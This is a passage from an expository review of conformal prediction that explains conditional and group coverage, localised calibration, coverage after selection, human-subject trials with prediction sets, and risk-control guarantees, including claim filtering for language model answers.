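Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, begin with per-query coverage and weaken it step by step. They note that coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$ for every query is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\Big] = 0 \quad \text{for every measurable function } f.$$

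The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\}$ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and $f$ sets the weight of each query. If $f$ is 1 for everyone, the condition is marginal coverage. If $f$ is 1 for patients under 25 and 0 for others, it is coverage for that age group. As $f$ is concentrated on smaller regions, the condition gets closer to coverage for a single query. The impossibility theorem rules out a useful method that satisfies the condition for all $f$, so Gibbs and colleagues require it only for all weighted sums of $d$ functions that the operator picks.

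For the clinic, three functions might be enough: one that is 1 for everyone, one that is 1 for women and one that is 1 for patients under 25. The threshold is then

$$q(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \mathbf{1}\{\text{woman}\} + \beta_2 \mathbf{1}\{\text{under 25}\}.$$

The class also contains $1 - \mathbf{1}\{\text{woman}\}$, so the guarantee holds for men too, and likewise for patients 25 and older. It does not hold for women under 25 as a group, because that would require the product of the two indicators. The clinic could add this product as a fourth function, which would give each of the four combinations of sex and age group its own threshold. It could also add age itself, and coverage would then hold for averages weighted by age, in which an 80-year-old counts twice as much as a 40-year-old.

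Gibbs and colleagues also use quantile regression, but they include the new query in the fit:

1. Take a candidate answer and compute its score.
2. Add this score to the $n$ calibration scores and fit the coefficients to all $n+1$.
3. Keep the candidate if its score is at or below the fitted threshold for the query.

The fit balances hits and misses over the $n+1$ cases. The query influences the fit in the same way as every other case, so it is exchangeable with them, and the balance also holds for the query on average. An efficient search avoids refitting for every candidate. If the only function is the constant 1, the method is the same as split conformal prediction.

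When the $d$ functions are indicators of groups, Gibbs and colleagues prove that every one of those groups satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\{Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G\} \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{d}{(n+1)\,P\{X \in G\}}.$$

The lower bound holds for every distribution if the data are independent draws, and the upper bound also requires continuous scores. With 999 calibration patients and the three functions above, coverage is between 90% and 90.6% for women, who are half of the patients. For patients under 25, who make up 4% of visits, the upper bound is 97.5%, so their ranges may be wider than necessary. A version that randomises the sets slightly covers both groups at exactly 90%. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) describes the same trade-off with a cap $K$ on how heavily any query may count. If the weights average 1, a group with 4% of the patients requires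 $K = 25$, and the error can reach $Kd/(n+1)$.

Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on data from 1,994 US communities, using a linear regression to predict the rate of violent crime. They chose functions equal to the percentages of residents who were Black, White, Hispanic and Asian. The method reached the 90% coverage target for the plain average and for all four averages weighted by these percentages, while split conformal prediction reached it only for the plain average. Coverage also improved in communities where a group's share of the population was in the top 10%, although the class of functions contained none for these communities.

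They also added a flexible part to the class for local averages over all the features, including age and income. They could not guarantee the target coverage for these averages, but the method estimates the error. The estimates indicated that coverage was too low in communities with older populations and too high in those with high median incomes. For two communities they examined more closely, the estimates agreed well with coverage on new data. These local averages were still broad, though, since each had an effective sample size of about 275 out of 694 test communities.

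In a second test, a neural network had to recognise from microscope images which of 1,339 genetic treatments cells had received. Conditions varied between laboratory experiments, but a new image would not be labelled with the experiment it came from. Gibbs and colleagues therefore trained another classifier to guess the experiment and used its probabilities as the functions. Coverage with a single threshold varied widely across 14 experiments and four cell types, and the new method brought it close to the target in all of them. However, the extra classifier was trained on other images from the same 14 experiments, so the result may not carry over to new experiments.

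A richer class requires more data. In simulations, adding more features unrelated to the answer made the sets larger and coverage less even. With more than $n$ functions, the fit can pass through every score, and the set then contains every possible answer. Leaving the query out of the fit, as Jung and colleagues do, is riskier. In the simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, it led to noticeable under-coverage with 10 or 20 calibration cases per function.

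### Calibrating on similar cases

Localised methods don't need a list of groups, because they give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the query. Lei and Wasserman's cells are an early version, which the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) classifies as Mondrian calibration. But a patient at the edge of a cell is compared with patients on the cell's far side and not with closer ones in the next cell. In *Localized Conformal Prediction*, Guan (2021) instead weights each calibration case according to its distance from the query.

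Taking the weighted 90th percentile of the scores would not preserve even marginal coverage, because the query is at the centre of its neighbourhood and the calibration cases are not. Guan's method corrects for this. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) describes the correction in terms of local ranks. Each case, including the query, gets the weighted share of its neighbours whose scores are no higher than its own. These shares are exchangeable, so an ordinary threshold on them gives marginal coverage for every distribution. Coverage near the target in each neighbourhood is likely in practice, but Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that proving it requires strong technical conditions.

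Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, get a local guarantee by adding randomness. For a 23-year-old patient, the method might draw a random age near 23, say 25, and weight the calibration patients by how close they are to 25. The ages of all patients whose draw comes out as 25 follow the clinic's age distribution, weighted by closeness to 25. Coverage averaged over these patients is at least 90% because the method weights the calibration patients in the same way. The operator decides how near an age must be to count as close. One disadvantage is that a second run for the same patient can draw a different age and produce a different range.

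These methods take no input specifying which groups the operator cares about. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) simulated four overlapping groups and found accurate coverage for the method of Gibbs and colleagues, but less accurate coverage for Hore and Barber's method and for split conformal prediction. The comparison favoured the method of Gibbs and colleagues because it received indicators for every combination of the four groups. On the crime data, Guan's method and that of Gibbs and colleagues had similar errors in local averages, but only the latter came with an estimate of the error.

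### Where the remaining error comes from

Researchers had mostly analysed these methods one at a time. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, brought several of them into one framework, based on what each method reveals about the data. Min and colleagues have a different aim, which is to explain how far conditional coverage is from its target. For a query or a group $t$, they prove a bound of the form

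$$\big|\,P\{Y \in C(X) \mid t\} - (1-\alpha)\,\big| \;\le\; C_t\,\big(\text{score error} + \text{calibration error} + \text{mismatch}\big).$$

The score error measures how far the learned score is from the one that unlimited data would give. The calibration error comes from having a limited number of calibration cases, after weighting. The mismatch is the difference between the threshold that $t$ needs and the threshold that the method would use with unlimited data. Hard queries that need a threshold of 3.29 and get 1.81 have a large mismatch. More data won't reduce it, so the operator has to change the score or the weights.

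The bound also allows comparisons between methods. For localised methods with neighbourhoods of radius $h$ and $d$ features, the total error is of order $(nh^d)^{-1/2} + h$, ignoring logarithms. The best $h$ gives an error of order $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, so halving the error takes 8 times as much data with one feature and about 4,000 times as much with ten. For the groups of Jung and colleagues, the error is of order $n^{-1/2}$, which is better than their own bound. The error of Gibbs and colleagues' method does not vanish as $n$ grows unless the chosen class can represent the threshold required for each query.

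These results need assumptions that marginal coverage doesn't. The data must be independent draws, and the learned score must converge to a fixed one and hardly change when a single case is replaced. The scores must be bounded, with no gaps in their distribution, and their distribution given $t$ must have no jumps. The last condition rules out per-query results for the four skin diagnoses, since the score for a given photograph can take at most four values. It also rules them out for any question with a single correct answer. Even where the theory applies, the constant $C_t$ is unknown and can differ between queries, so a doctor can't turn the bound into a percentage for one patient.

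Simulations by Min and colleagues show that the gains can be modest. With ten features, 500 calibration cases and a 90% target, they measured the average distance between a query's coverage and the target under three patterns of noise. Ordinary calibration was off by 10.4, 6.2 and 3.4 points, and Guan's method by 10.2, 5.6 and 3.2. The best of the five conditional methods reduced the error to 3.0 and 1.4 points for the second and third patterns, but no method got below 9.7 for the first. They also give a criterion for choosing between methods, based on whether hits and misses balance in small neighbourhoods. This criterion picked methods close to the best of 20 candidates, whereas choosing the method with the smallest sets usually gave a result near the middle.

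### Choosing the groups

A group guarantee is again an average, but it limits how low coverage can fall for a smaller class within the group. If a named group has 90% coverage, a class that makes up a share $s$ of it has coverage of at least $1 - 0.10/s$, by the averaging argument behind Markov's inequality. In the clinic example, women are five of the 12 patients under 25, so a 90% guarantee for patients under 25 implies at least 76% coverage for the women among them. For a class that makes up a tenth of the group or less, such as women under 25 with a rare kidney disease, the bound is zero.

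The 23-year-old woman still belongs to several groups. With guarantees for women and for patients under 25, each group's coverage is at least 90% on average over calibration sets. This improves on the 17% that patients under 25 had before, but the two groups' rates can still differ.

The operator must define the groups before calibration. If the operator uses the calibration scores to choose the groups, the calibration cases in a group are no longer exchangeable with new ones. The operator can search one dataset for groups with low coverage and calibrate on another, but may still miss some groups.

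Kaur and colleagues offer a partial solution that needs no information about people's group membership. They found that when a classifier's first choice is wrong, coverage falls as its confidence rises. They therefore use the method of Gibbs and colleagues with groups defined by the classifier's confidence and by a trust score. The trust score compares the query's distance to the nearest training example of any other class with its distance to the nearest example of the predicted class, and a low value suggests that the prediction is wrong. This made coverage more even on most of their image datasets, and it improved coverage across skin types even though the method had no skin-type labels.

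The best reply to these objections is that a guarantee can prevent the harms people care about without covering every conceivable class. Doctors already know, for example, that missing a melanoma is worse than missing eczema. Gibbs and colleagues likewise recommend using knowledge of the subject to choose the functions. This reply seems right for harms that somebody can describe in advance and that have enough labelled cases. A hospital can publish its list of groups, and patients or regulators can ask for additions. The reply is much less convincing for a patient whose risk comes from an unusual combination of features, because that combination is unlikely to be on anybody's list.

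## Coverage among the answers people act on

An operator groups patients by what it knows about them before the model runs, but users also group queries by the output they see. A doctor may act on a single diagnosis but order a test when the model returns three. That doctor needs to know the coverage among queries that received a set like the one on the screen.

Suppose that a tool with a 90% guarantee handles 1,000 queries as follows:

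| Set shown | Queries | Sets with the correct answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 600 | 504 | 84% |
| Several answers | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The tool meets its guarantee exactly, but someone who acts on the single answers and refers the other queries to a colleague is wrong in 96 of 600 cases (16%).

Unlike per-query coverage, coverage given the set shown holds the output fixed, at some set $c$, and lets the query vary:

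$$P\{Y \in C(X) \mid C(X) = c\}.$$

Many photographs can produce the set {eczema}. Once the threshold is fixed, coverage for {eczema} is the average of the per-query coverages of all those photographs. The 84% in the table is a broader average, taken over all sets with one member.

For yes-or-no questions, some imbalance is unavoidable. A set with both answers is always right, so every miss comes from a set with one answer or none. If no set is empty and single answers make up a share $s$ of the output, an overall miss rate of $\alpha$ means a miss rate of $\alpha/s$ among the single answers. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $s = 0.40$, that is 25%. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an extreme case from drug discovery, where the question was whether a compound is active. The method had an allowed miss rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the sets that contained only "active" were wrong.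 An overall miss rate of 1% permits this if such sets are at most about 3% of the total.

With more possible answers, coverage can be lower for either small or large sets. Sharma and Dutta found the lowest coverage among the largest sets. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues found a small imbalance for 25,000 ordinary photographs. With a 95% target, coverage was 96% for sets with at most one label, 95% for sets with 2 to 15 labels and 97–98% for larger ones.

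### Empty sets at random

If every query had 90% coverage with the threshold in use, every set would have it too, provided that the method always returns the same set for the same query. This may not hold if the method uses random numbers. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a deliberately bad method.

In their example, 60% of patients recover within four years of a treatment and 80% within five. Alice, a doctor, tells every patient "zero to four years" and is right 60% of the time. Bob, another doctor, tells a random three quarters of patients "zero to five years" and the rest "zero years", meaning that they will recover at once. Bob is right for $0.75 \times 0.80 = 60\%$ of patients. His intervals average 3.75 years, compared with Alice's four, so his method is better by the usual criteria of coverage and length.

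The general construction returns an empty set with probability $1-p$, and otherwise a set from an ordinary method with its coverage raised to $(1-\alpha)/p$. With a 90% target and $p = 0.95$, one set in twenty is empty and the others have 94.7% coverage, so the average is $0.95 \times 0.947 = 90\%$. Per-query coverage is also 90% if the ordinary method has per-query coverage at the raised level, because the choice to return an empty set doesn't depend on the query. But no set a user sees has a 90% chance of being right. Users can tell that an empty set is wrong, and any other set is right 94.7% of the time.

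The trick shortens intervals only if the wider interval provides more coverage per unit of length. Bob's long interval does, since it provides 80% coverage with a length of five years, while his short one provides 60% with four. With normally distributed errors and a 90% target, the same trick at $p = 0.95$ would make the average interval 12% longer. The trick did shorten intervals in a simulation by Min, Lu and colleagues in which the answers formed two clusters, one on either side of the model's prediction. The average length fell by only about 3% at an 80% target.

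Nobody would knowingly deploy Bob's method, and a user would notice the empty sets. Min, Lu and colleagues mention a variant that is harder to notice because it replaces the empty sets with narrow ones. Suppose a method gives each patient an interval with 45% coverage one time in ten and an interval with 95% coverage otherwise. Per-query coverage is $0.1 \times 0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 90\%$ for every patient. A patient with a narrow interval would probably take it as a sign of confidence, although such intervals miss the true value 55% of the time.

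To detect such tricks, Min, Lu and colleagues propose measuring how much the set for one query varies between runs. Some serious methods, including Hore and Barber's localised method, also produce sets that vary, so a high value is a reason to look for the source of the randomness but doesn't prove that the method is bad.

### Two ways to count errors after a selection

Users select queries by many rules besides the size of the set. A laboratory may test the compounds with the highest predicted activity, and a hospital may follow up the patients with the highest predicted risk that its budget allows. If $m$ new queries arrive together and $S$ is the selected group, selection-conditional coverage requires

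$$P\{Y_j \in C(X_j) \mid j \in S\} \ge 1-\alpha$$

for every query $j$ in the batch. In the example with 1,000 queries, selecting the single answers gives 84%.

The false coverage rate, which Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli introduced in 2005 for confidence intervals, is the expected share of selected sets that miss:

$$\text{FCR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of selected sets that miss}}{\max(\text{number selected},\, 1)}\right].$$

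A batch in which the user selects nothing counts as zero in the false coverage rate. Jin and Ren point out that this makes the rate uninformative when queries arrive one at a time. With $m = 1$, it is the probability that the query is selected and its set misses, which is at most $\alpha$ for any method with marginal coverage. In the example, a single query has a 60% chance of producing a single answer, so the false coverage rate is $0.60 \times 0.16 = 9.6\%$. This is within the 10% limit, even though 16% of the answers the user acts on are wrong. For batches of ten similar queries, the rate is very close to 16%, because the user nearly always selects at least one.

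The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a clinic selects nine patients on each busy day and gives all nine a correct set, but selects one patient on each quiet day and gives that patient a wrong one. If the two kinds of day are equally common, 10% of selected patients get a wrong set, but the false coverage rate is the average of 0% and 100%, or 50%. A patient would care about the first figure, and a manager who reviews each day's work might prefer the second. Jin and Ren prove that both error rates stay within their target level if selection-conditional coverage also holds separately for each possible number of selected queries.

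### Recalibrating for a known selection rule

Selection breaks the usual proof because a selected query is no longer interchangeable with all the calibration cases. Jin and Ren repair it by finding the cases with which it still is. For a selected query and a candidate answer, their method works as follows:

1. Swap the query with one calibration case, so that the case takes the query's place in the batch and the query, with the candidate answer attached, joins the calibration set.
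2. Apply the selection rule again. If it selects the case that is now in the query's place, put that case in the reference set.
3. Repeat this for every calibration case.
4. Compute the threshold from the scores in the reference set alone, and keep the candidate if its score is at or below that threshold.

Simple rules make the swaps unnecessary. Suppose a clinic sees 20 patients a day and follows up the five with the highest predicted risk. The reference set is then all calibration patients whose predicted risk is above the sixth highest among that day's patients.

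For the rule "act on single answers", the method first computes ordinary sets and then recalibrates the queries that got a single answer. The reference set contains the calibration cases that would have got single answers themselves, apart from a small correction because a swap can move the first threshold slightly. With 1,000 calibration cases like the queries in the example, the reference set has about 600 cases, and the first threshold covers only 84% of them. The new threshold has rank $\lceil 0.90 \times 601 \rceil = 541$ among their scores. It is higher than the first, so some queries that had one answer now have two.

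Coverage among the selected queries is then at least 90% on average, for any exchangeable data. If no scores are tied, it exceeds 90% by at most the expected value of $1/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the number of reference cases. A very strict selection rule leaves few reference cases, and with fewer than nine, the prediction set must again contain every possible answer.

Jin and Ren tested the method on hospital records, predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care. They selected patients whose first interval was at most five days long, as a hospital might if it treats short intervals as reliable. Coverage among these patients was below the target, and recalibration restored it by widening the intervals. In a test on 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV, the direction of the error depended on the nonconformity score. With one score, ordinary sets had too little coverage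 for the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and too much for those with the highest. Another score reversed this pattern.

The operator has to know the selection rule, and users may not follow a fixed one. They may also select again after the recalibration. A doctor who then acts only on the answers that are still single is using a new rule, and the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Error rates of systems that abstain

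A system that abstains selects which queries to answer and flags the rest for a person. Its error rate can refer to all queries or only to those it answered. If the system answers a share $a$ of all queries, and wrong answers make up a share $e$ of all queries, the error rate among its answers is $e/a$. In the running example, a system that answers only when its set has one member gives wrong answers to 9.6% of all queries, but 16% of its answers are wrong. If a system answers 20% of all queries and gives wrong answers to 10% of all queries, half of its answers are wrong.

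*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* reports the errors and flags for a system that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies. The last column below is calculated from its figures. The number of atypical biopsies is estimated from the reported percentages.

| Biopsies | Cases | Flagged as unreliable | Errors | Errors among all cases | Errors among answered cases |
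|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory and scanner | 794 | 175 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Atypical prostate tissue | about 178 | 143 | 3 | 2% | 8–9% |

The choice of denominator hardly matters for ordinary biopsies. But if a pathologist reads "2% errors" and relies on an unflagged result for atypical tissue, the error rate is about four times as high, though three errors are too few for a precise estimate. The flags are still useful, because the system was wrong on 25% of the atypical cases without them, and flagging cases at random would have left the error rate among the answers at about 25%.

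An operator can directly limit the rate of errors that matter for the action taken, but this requires enough relevant cases. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) does this for severe errors in clinical actions based on medical images. It could certify a limit of 5% in two of three settings, but it could not certify 1% in any, because there were too few severe cases even with no observed errors. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 1%, an auditor needs 299 cases without an error, because $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. A limit of 5% requires 59 such cases. Testing several claims at once raises both numbers.

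### What people do with prediction sets

Coverage is how often the set contains the correct answer, but somebody still has to pick that answer out. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two simulated users. An expert recognises the correct answer whenever the set contains it, so their accuracy equals the coverage. A guesser picks a member of the set at random. With 90% coverage and 30 labels in every set, the expert would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 3%. Experiments are needed to find out where real people fall between these extremes.

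Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 participants recruited online. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal prediction set. The two displays had about the same coverage, between 92% and 98% depending on the task, and participants saw this figure.

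The effect sizes below are differences in mean accuracy, divided by the standard deviation between participants.

| Task | Average set size | Model's accuracy alone | Effect compared with no help | Effect compared with top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 83% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 67% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 91% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three answers. Coverage was equal, so it can't explain this advantage. The conformal sets were smaller on average, and their size showed participants how uncertain the model was, but the trial doesn't separate these two effects. In a follow-up with the same emotion model and slightly larger sets, averaging 2.77 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

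Participants benefited most from sets with a single answer, which had the lowest coverage in the running example. They chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as its stated coverage, for example 92% in both cases for emotions. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying set sizes may help people judge when to trust a set. The match in the averages is weak evidence for this, because the 8% of sets that participants rejected may not have been the ones that missed the correct answer. On two of the three tasks, people with prediction sets were less accurate than the model's first choice alone.

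Zhang and colleagues gave people a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels for each image. They divided 600 participants equally among four displays and had each label 16 images, 12 of which had heavy blur, snow or frost added. One display showed prediction sets with a 95% coverage target. Unlike the other two displays with predictions, it didn't show the model's probabilities.

| Images | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
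|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Distorted and hard, sets averaging 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted and hard, sets averaging 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Overall, prediction sets were hardly better than the model's top answer. They helped with the hard distorted images in the second row, but in the third row they were no better than no help. The sets contained the correct label for 90% of the images in both rows, so real users differed greatly from the simulated expert. For easy distorted images, the sets always contained the correct label, yet participants were right 80% of the time with the sets and 90% with the top answer alone.

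Set size also mattered for undistorted images. Participants labelled 74% of the hard ones correctly when the sets averaged 8 labels, compared with 53% when they averaged about 51. The images with larger sets may also have been harder for people. But for 60% of the wrong answers that participants gave with prediction sets, the set included the correct label.

A group can even have higher coverage and benefit less. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this with 600 participants and three new tasks: guessing a person's occupation from a photograph, guessing it from a short biography, and recognising emotion in a voice recording. Groups were defined by the age or gender of the person being judged. Some participants saw sets from a single threshold with a 90% target, and others saw sets from a separate threshold for each group,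 which equalises coverage.

For each group, the researchers estimated how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer compared with no help. The last two columns show the largest of these estimates divided by the smallest, so 1 means equal benefit.

| Task | Coverage gap, one threshold | Coverage gap, separate thresholds | Size gap, one threshold | Size gap, separate thresholds | Benefit ratio, one threshold | Benefit ratio, separate thresholds |
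|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 points | 2.6 points | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | 2.7 points | 0.0 points | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices | 3.9 points | 0.6 points | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Separate thresholds made coverage more equal but the benefit less equal in all three tasks, probably because they give larger sets to the groups on which the model performs worse, and people find larger sets less useful. Compared with no help, the odds of a correct answer for photographs of older people were 8% higher with a single threshold and 9% lower with separate ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The benefit ratios are also noisy, and the ratio of the largest estimate to the smallest tends to exceed 1 even if all groups benefit equally, especially with four age groups. The consistent direction of the results across three independent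 tasks is better evidence than any one ratio.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead of coverage. This would suit a task where only accuracy matters, but it would also hide from users that the model is less reliable for some groups. Romano and colleagues left the difference in width visible so that users could see this.

### Choosing within a set

Hullman and colleagues argue that the difficulty is more fundamental than the size of the sets. Under decision theory, people with accurate probabilities should average each action's losses over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and take the action with the smallest average. A prediction set doesn't provide these probabilities or even indicate which of its members is more likely, and neither does the coverage level.

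Suppose a dermatology tool with a 90% coverage guarantee returns the set {eczema, melanoma}. The doctor can prescribe a cream, which has a loss of 0 for eczema and 100 for melanoma, or order a biopsy, which has a loss of 5 either way. If the probability of melanoma is 1%, the cream has an expected loss of 1 and is the better choice. If the probability is 20%, the cream's expected loss is 20 and the doctor should order the biopsy, even though the set and its guarantee are the same.

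People have to fill this gap somehow, and Hullman and colleagues describe several ways in which they might:

- They might treat every member of the set as equally likely and ignore everything outside it.
- They might start from their own estimates of how common each answer is, give the set as a whole a probability equal to its stated coverage, and divide that among its members in proportion to those estimates. This applies the average to a single set, so someone who did it with the single answers in the running example would be too confident.
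- They might learn from past cases how often each answer was correct when the tool showed a given set. This is the best strategy for someone who has only the set to go on, and it uses coverage given the set shown instead of the overall 90%. But four diagnoses can form 16 different sets and 20 can form more than a million, so most sets would have no track record.

Organisations often keep a doctor in charge because the doctor may know things that the model doesn't. A doctor who knew exactly how symptoms relate to diagnoses would learn nothing from a prediction set, but one with only partial knowledge could benefit. However, a coverage guarantee based on the model's information need not hold once the doctor's information is added. A set can also contain answers that experts would dismiss. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images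 of cervical cells with labels from several experts, and found that the sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

There is a good reply for people who want to guard against the worst case. They can take the action whose largest loss over the members of the set is smallest:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\, \max_{y \in C(x)} L(a, y).$$

For {eczema, melanoma}, the rule selects the biopsy, because its largest loss is 5 and the cream's is 100. The rule needs no probabilities. The actual loss is no larger than the maximum the doctor allowed for whenever the set contains the correct answer, which happens in at least 90% of cases on average. Hullman and colleagues report a stronger result from 2025 by Shayan Kiyani and colleagues. If a cautious decision maker knows only the set and its marginal coverage, and wants the best loss limit that can be guaranteed with that coverage,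 the rule is optimal for any miscoverage level up to 50%. Some clinicians described a similar approach in interviews, saying they would use a set to rule out dangerous conditions before starting a treatment.

The rule protects only against the worst case within the set. In the earlier skin example, the set was {eczema, psoriasis}, which left out melanoma even though the model assigned it a probability of 14%. A doctor who followed the rule would skip the biopsy. But if the model's 14% is accurate, skipping the biopsy has an expected loss of at least 14, compared with 5 for ordering it. The 90% guarantee that losses stay within the limit is also an average over all queries. For the single answers in the running example, the correct answer is outside the set 16% of the time, and the loss may then exceed the limit.

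The trials can't show whether prediction sets help cautious decision makers, because they all paid participants for correct answers and no mistake cost more than another. Hullman and colleagues object to accuracy as a general measure of good decisions because, for example, ordering a biopsy can be the right decision even if the patient turns out to have eczema. A fairer test would give prediction sets to doctors and score their decisions by the harm each kind of mistake causes.

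## Risk guarantees for language model answers

Coverage counts every miss as equally bad. With risk control, the operator defines a loss, usually a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad an output is, and the method limits the average loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the average loss is the miss rate, so coverage is a special case. The more general version suits language models because nobody can list all possible biographies of a person and report a set of them. But an operator can delete the doubtful statements from a single answer and limit how many false ones remain on average.

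### Two kinds of risk guarantee

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the expected loss. Their method has a setting $\lambda$ that makes the output more cautious as it rises, for example by marking more of a scan as possible tumour. The loss $L_i(\lambda)$ of each example $i$ must never increase with $\lambda$. If $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ calibration examples, the method takes the smallest $\lambda$ for which

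$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The term $1/(n+1)$ comes from assuming that the new query has the largest possible loss. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 0.10$, the average loss on the calibration examples can be at most 9/99. For hits and misses, this gives the same threshold as before, the 90th smallest score.

The proof again relies on exchangeability. If we knew the new query's loss, we could choose the smallest $\lambda$ at which all $n+1$ losses average at most $\alpha$. The new query is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases, so its expected loss at that setting would be at most $\alpha$. The method's actual choice $\hat\lambda$ is at least as cautious, and therefore

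$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha.$$

As with marginal coverage, the expectation is over calibration sets and queries together. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, where the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and 1,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.9% over 1,000 random splits of the data. A model could reach that average by missing a tenth of every polyp or by missing one polyp in ten completely. The guarantee allows both, although the second would be much worse for the patients whose polyps were missed.

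The other kind of guarantee has a separate parameter for bad luck in calibration. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, write $R(\lambda)$ for the loss averaged over queries at a fixed setting and require

$$P_D\big\{R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big\} \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the calibration set $D$ alone, because $R$ is already an average over queries. This is the same change as from marginal to calibration-conditional coverage. The method computes an upper confidence bound on $R(\lambda)$ for every setting and picks the least cautious setting for which the bound is below $\alpha$ both there and at every more cautious setting. With the simplest bound, Hoeffding's, the average calibration loss has to be below $\alpha - \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. For 1,000 examples, $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this limit is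 6.1%, compared with 9.9% for conformal risk control. With fewer than 150 examples, no setting qualifies. Bates and colleagues recommend sharper bounds, which need less data when the loss varies little.

*Learn then Test* (2021) gives the same kind of guarantee for losses that can rise as the setting becomes more cautious. It uses the calibration set to test, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that the risk is above $\alpha$. It corrects for the number of tests, so the chance of wrongly accepting even one setting is at most $\delta$. The operator may then use any accepted setting.

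### What the 5% refers to

Suppose a company sells a writing assistant with $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, where the loss is the share of false claims in an answer. Customers who see "10%" and "95% confidence" side by side can easily assume that both numbers apply to the answer in front of them.

| Reading | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| "There is a 95% chance that at most 10% of the claims in this answer are false." | No |
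| "For 95% of prompts, at most 10% of the claims are false." | No |
| "At least 95% of calibration sets lead to a setting at which the share of false claims, averaged over prompts, is at most 10%." | Yes |

If 100 companies calibrate the same assistant on separate samples, about 95 or more of them will get an average share of false claims per answer of 10% or less. At one of these companies, 80% of answers might contain no false claims while half of the claims in each of the other 20% are false, which averages $0.20 \times 0.50 = 10\%$. An answer then has a 20% chance of exceeding the 10% limit, although $\delta$ is 5%, because $\delta$ bounds the chance that a company's average exceeds the limit. At the remaining companies, the average across all customers is above 10%.

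To make the second reading true, an operator has to use a different loss, one that equals 1 if more than 10% of an answer's claims are false and 0 otherwise, and keep its average below 5%. The guarantee would still be an average over prompts.

Bates and colleagues overstate their guarantee in an introductory example. A tool that reads brain scans incurs a loss of 100 for missing a stroke and 0.1 for failing to recognise a normal scan. They write that "a doctor could safely exclude diagnoses outside the set". But if strokes account for 1% of scans, a tool that misses every stroke and makes no other mistakes has an average loss of only 1. The guarantee bounds only the average loss, so whether a doctor can safely exclude a stroke depends on the chosen limit and on how the losses are spread over patients.

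### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied conformal prediction to long answers by filtering their claims:

1. A language model splits an answer into separate claims that somebody could check one at a time.
2. A scoring rule gives every claim a confidence. It might ask a model how sure it is, or count how often the claim recurs when the model answers the same prompt again.
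3. For each calibration prompt, somebody labels the claims as true or false. The answer's nonconformity score is the highest confidence of any false claim in it, or zero if all its claims are true.
4. The threshold is the score with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, as in split conformal prediction.
5. For a new prompt, the filter deletes every claim whose confidence is at or below the threshold.

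Suppose that there are 99 calibration prompts, the target is 90%, and the 90th smallest score is 0.85. A new biography, again with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Claim | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Vienna. | 0.96 | yes |
| She trained as a chemist. | 0.91 | yes |
| She moved to London in 1938. | 0.74 | no |
| She published three novels. | 0.52 | no |

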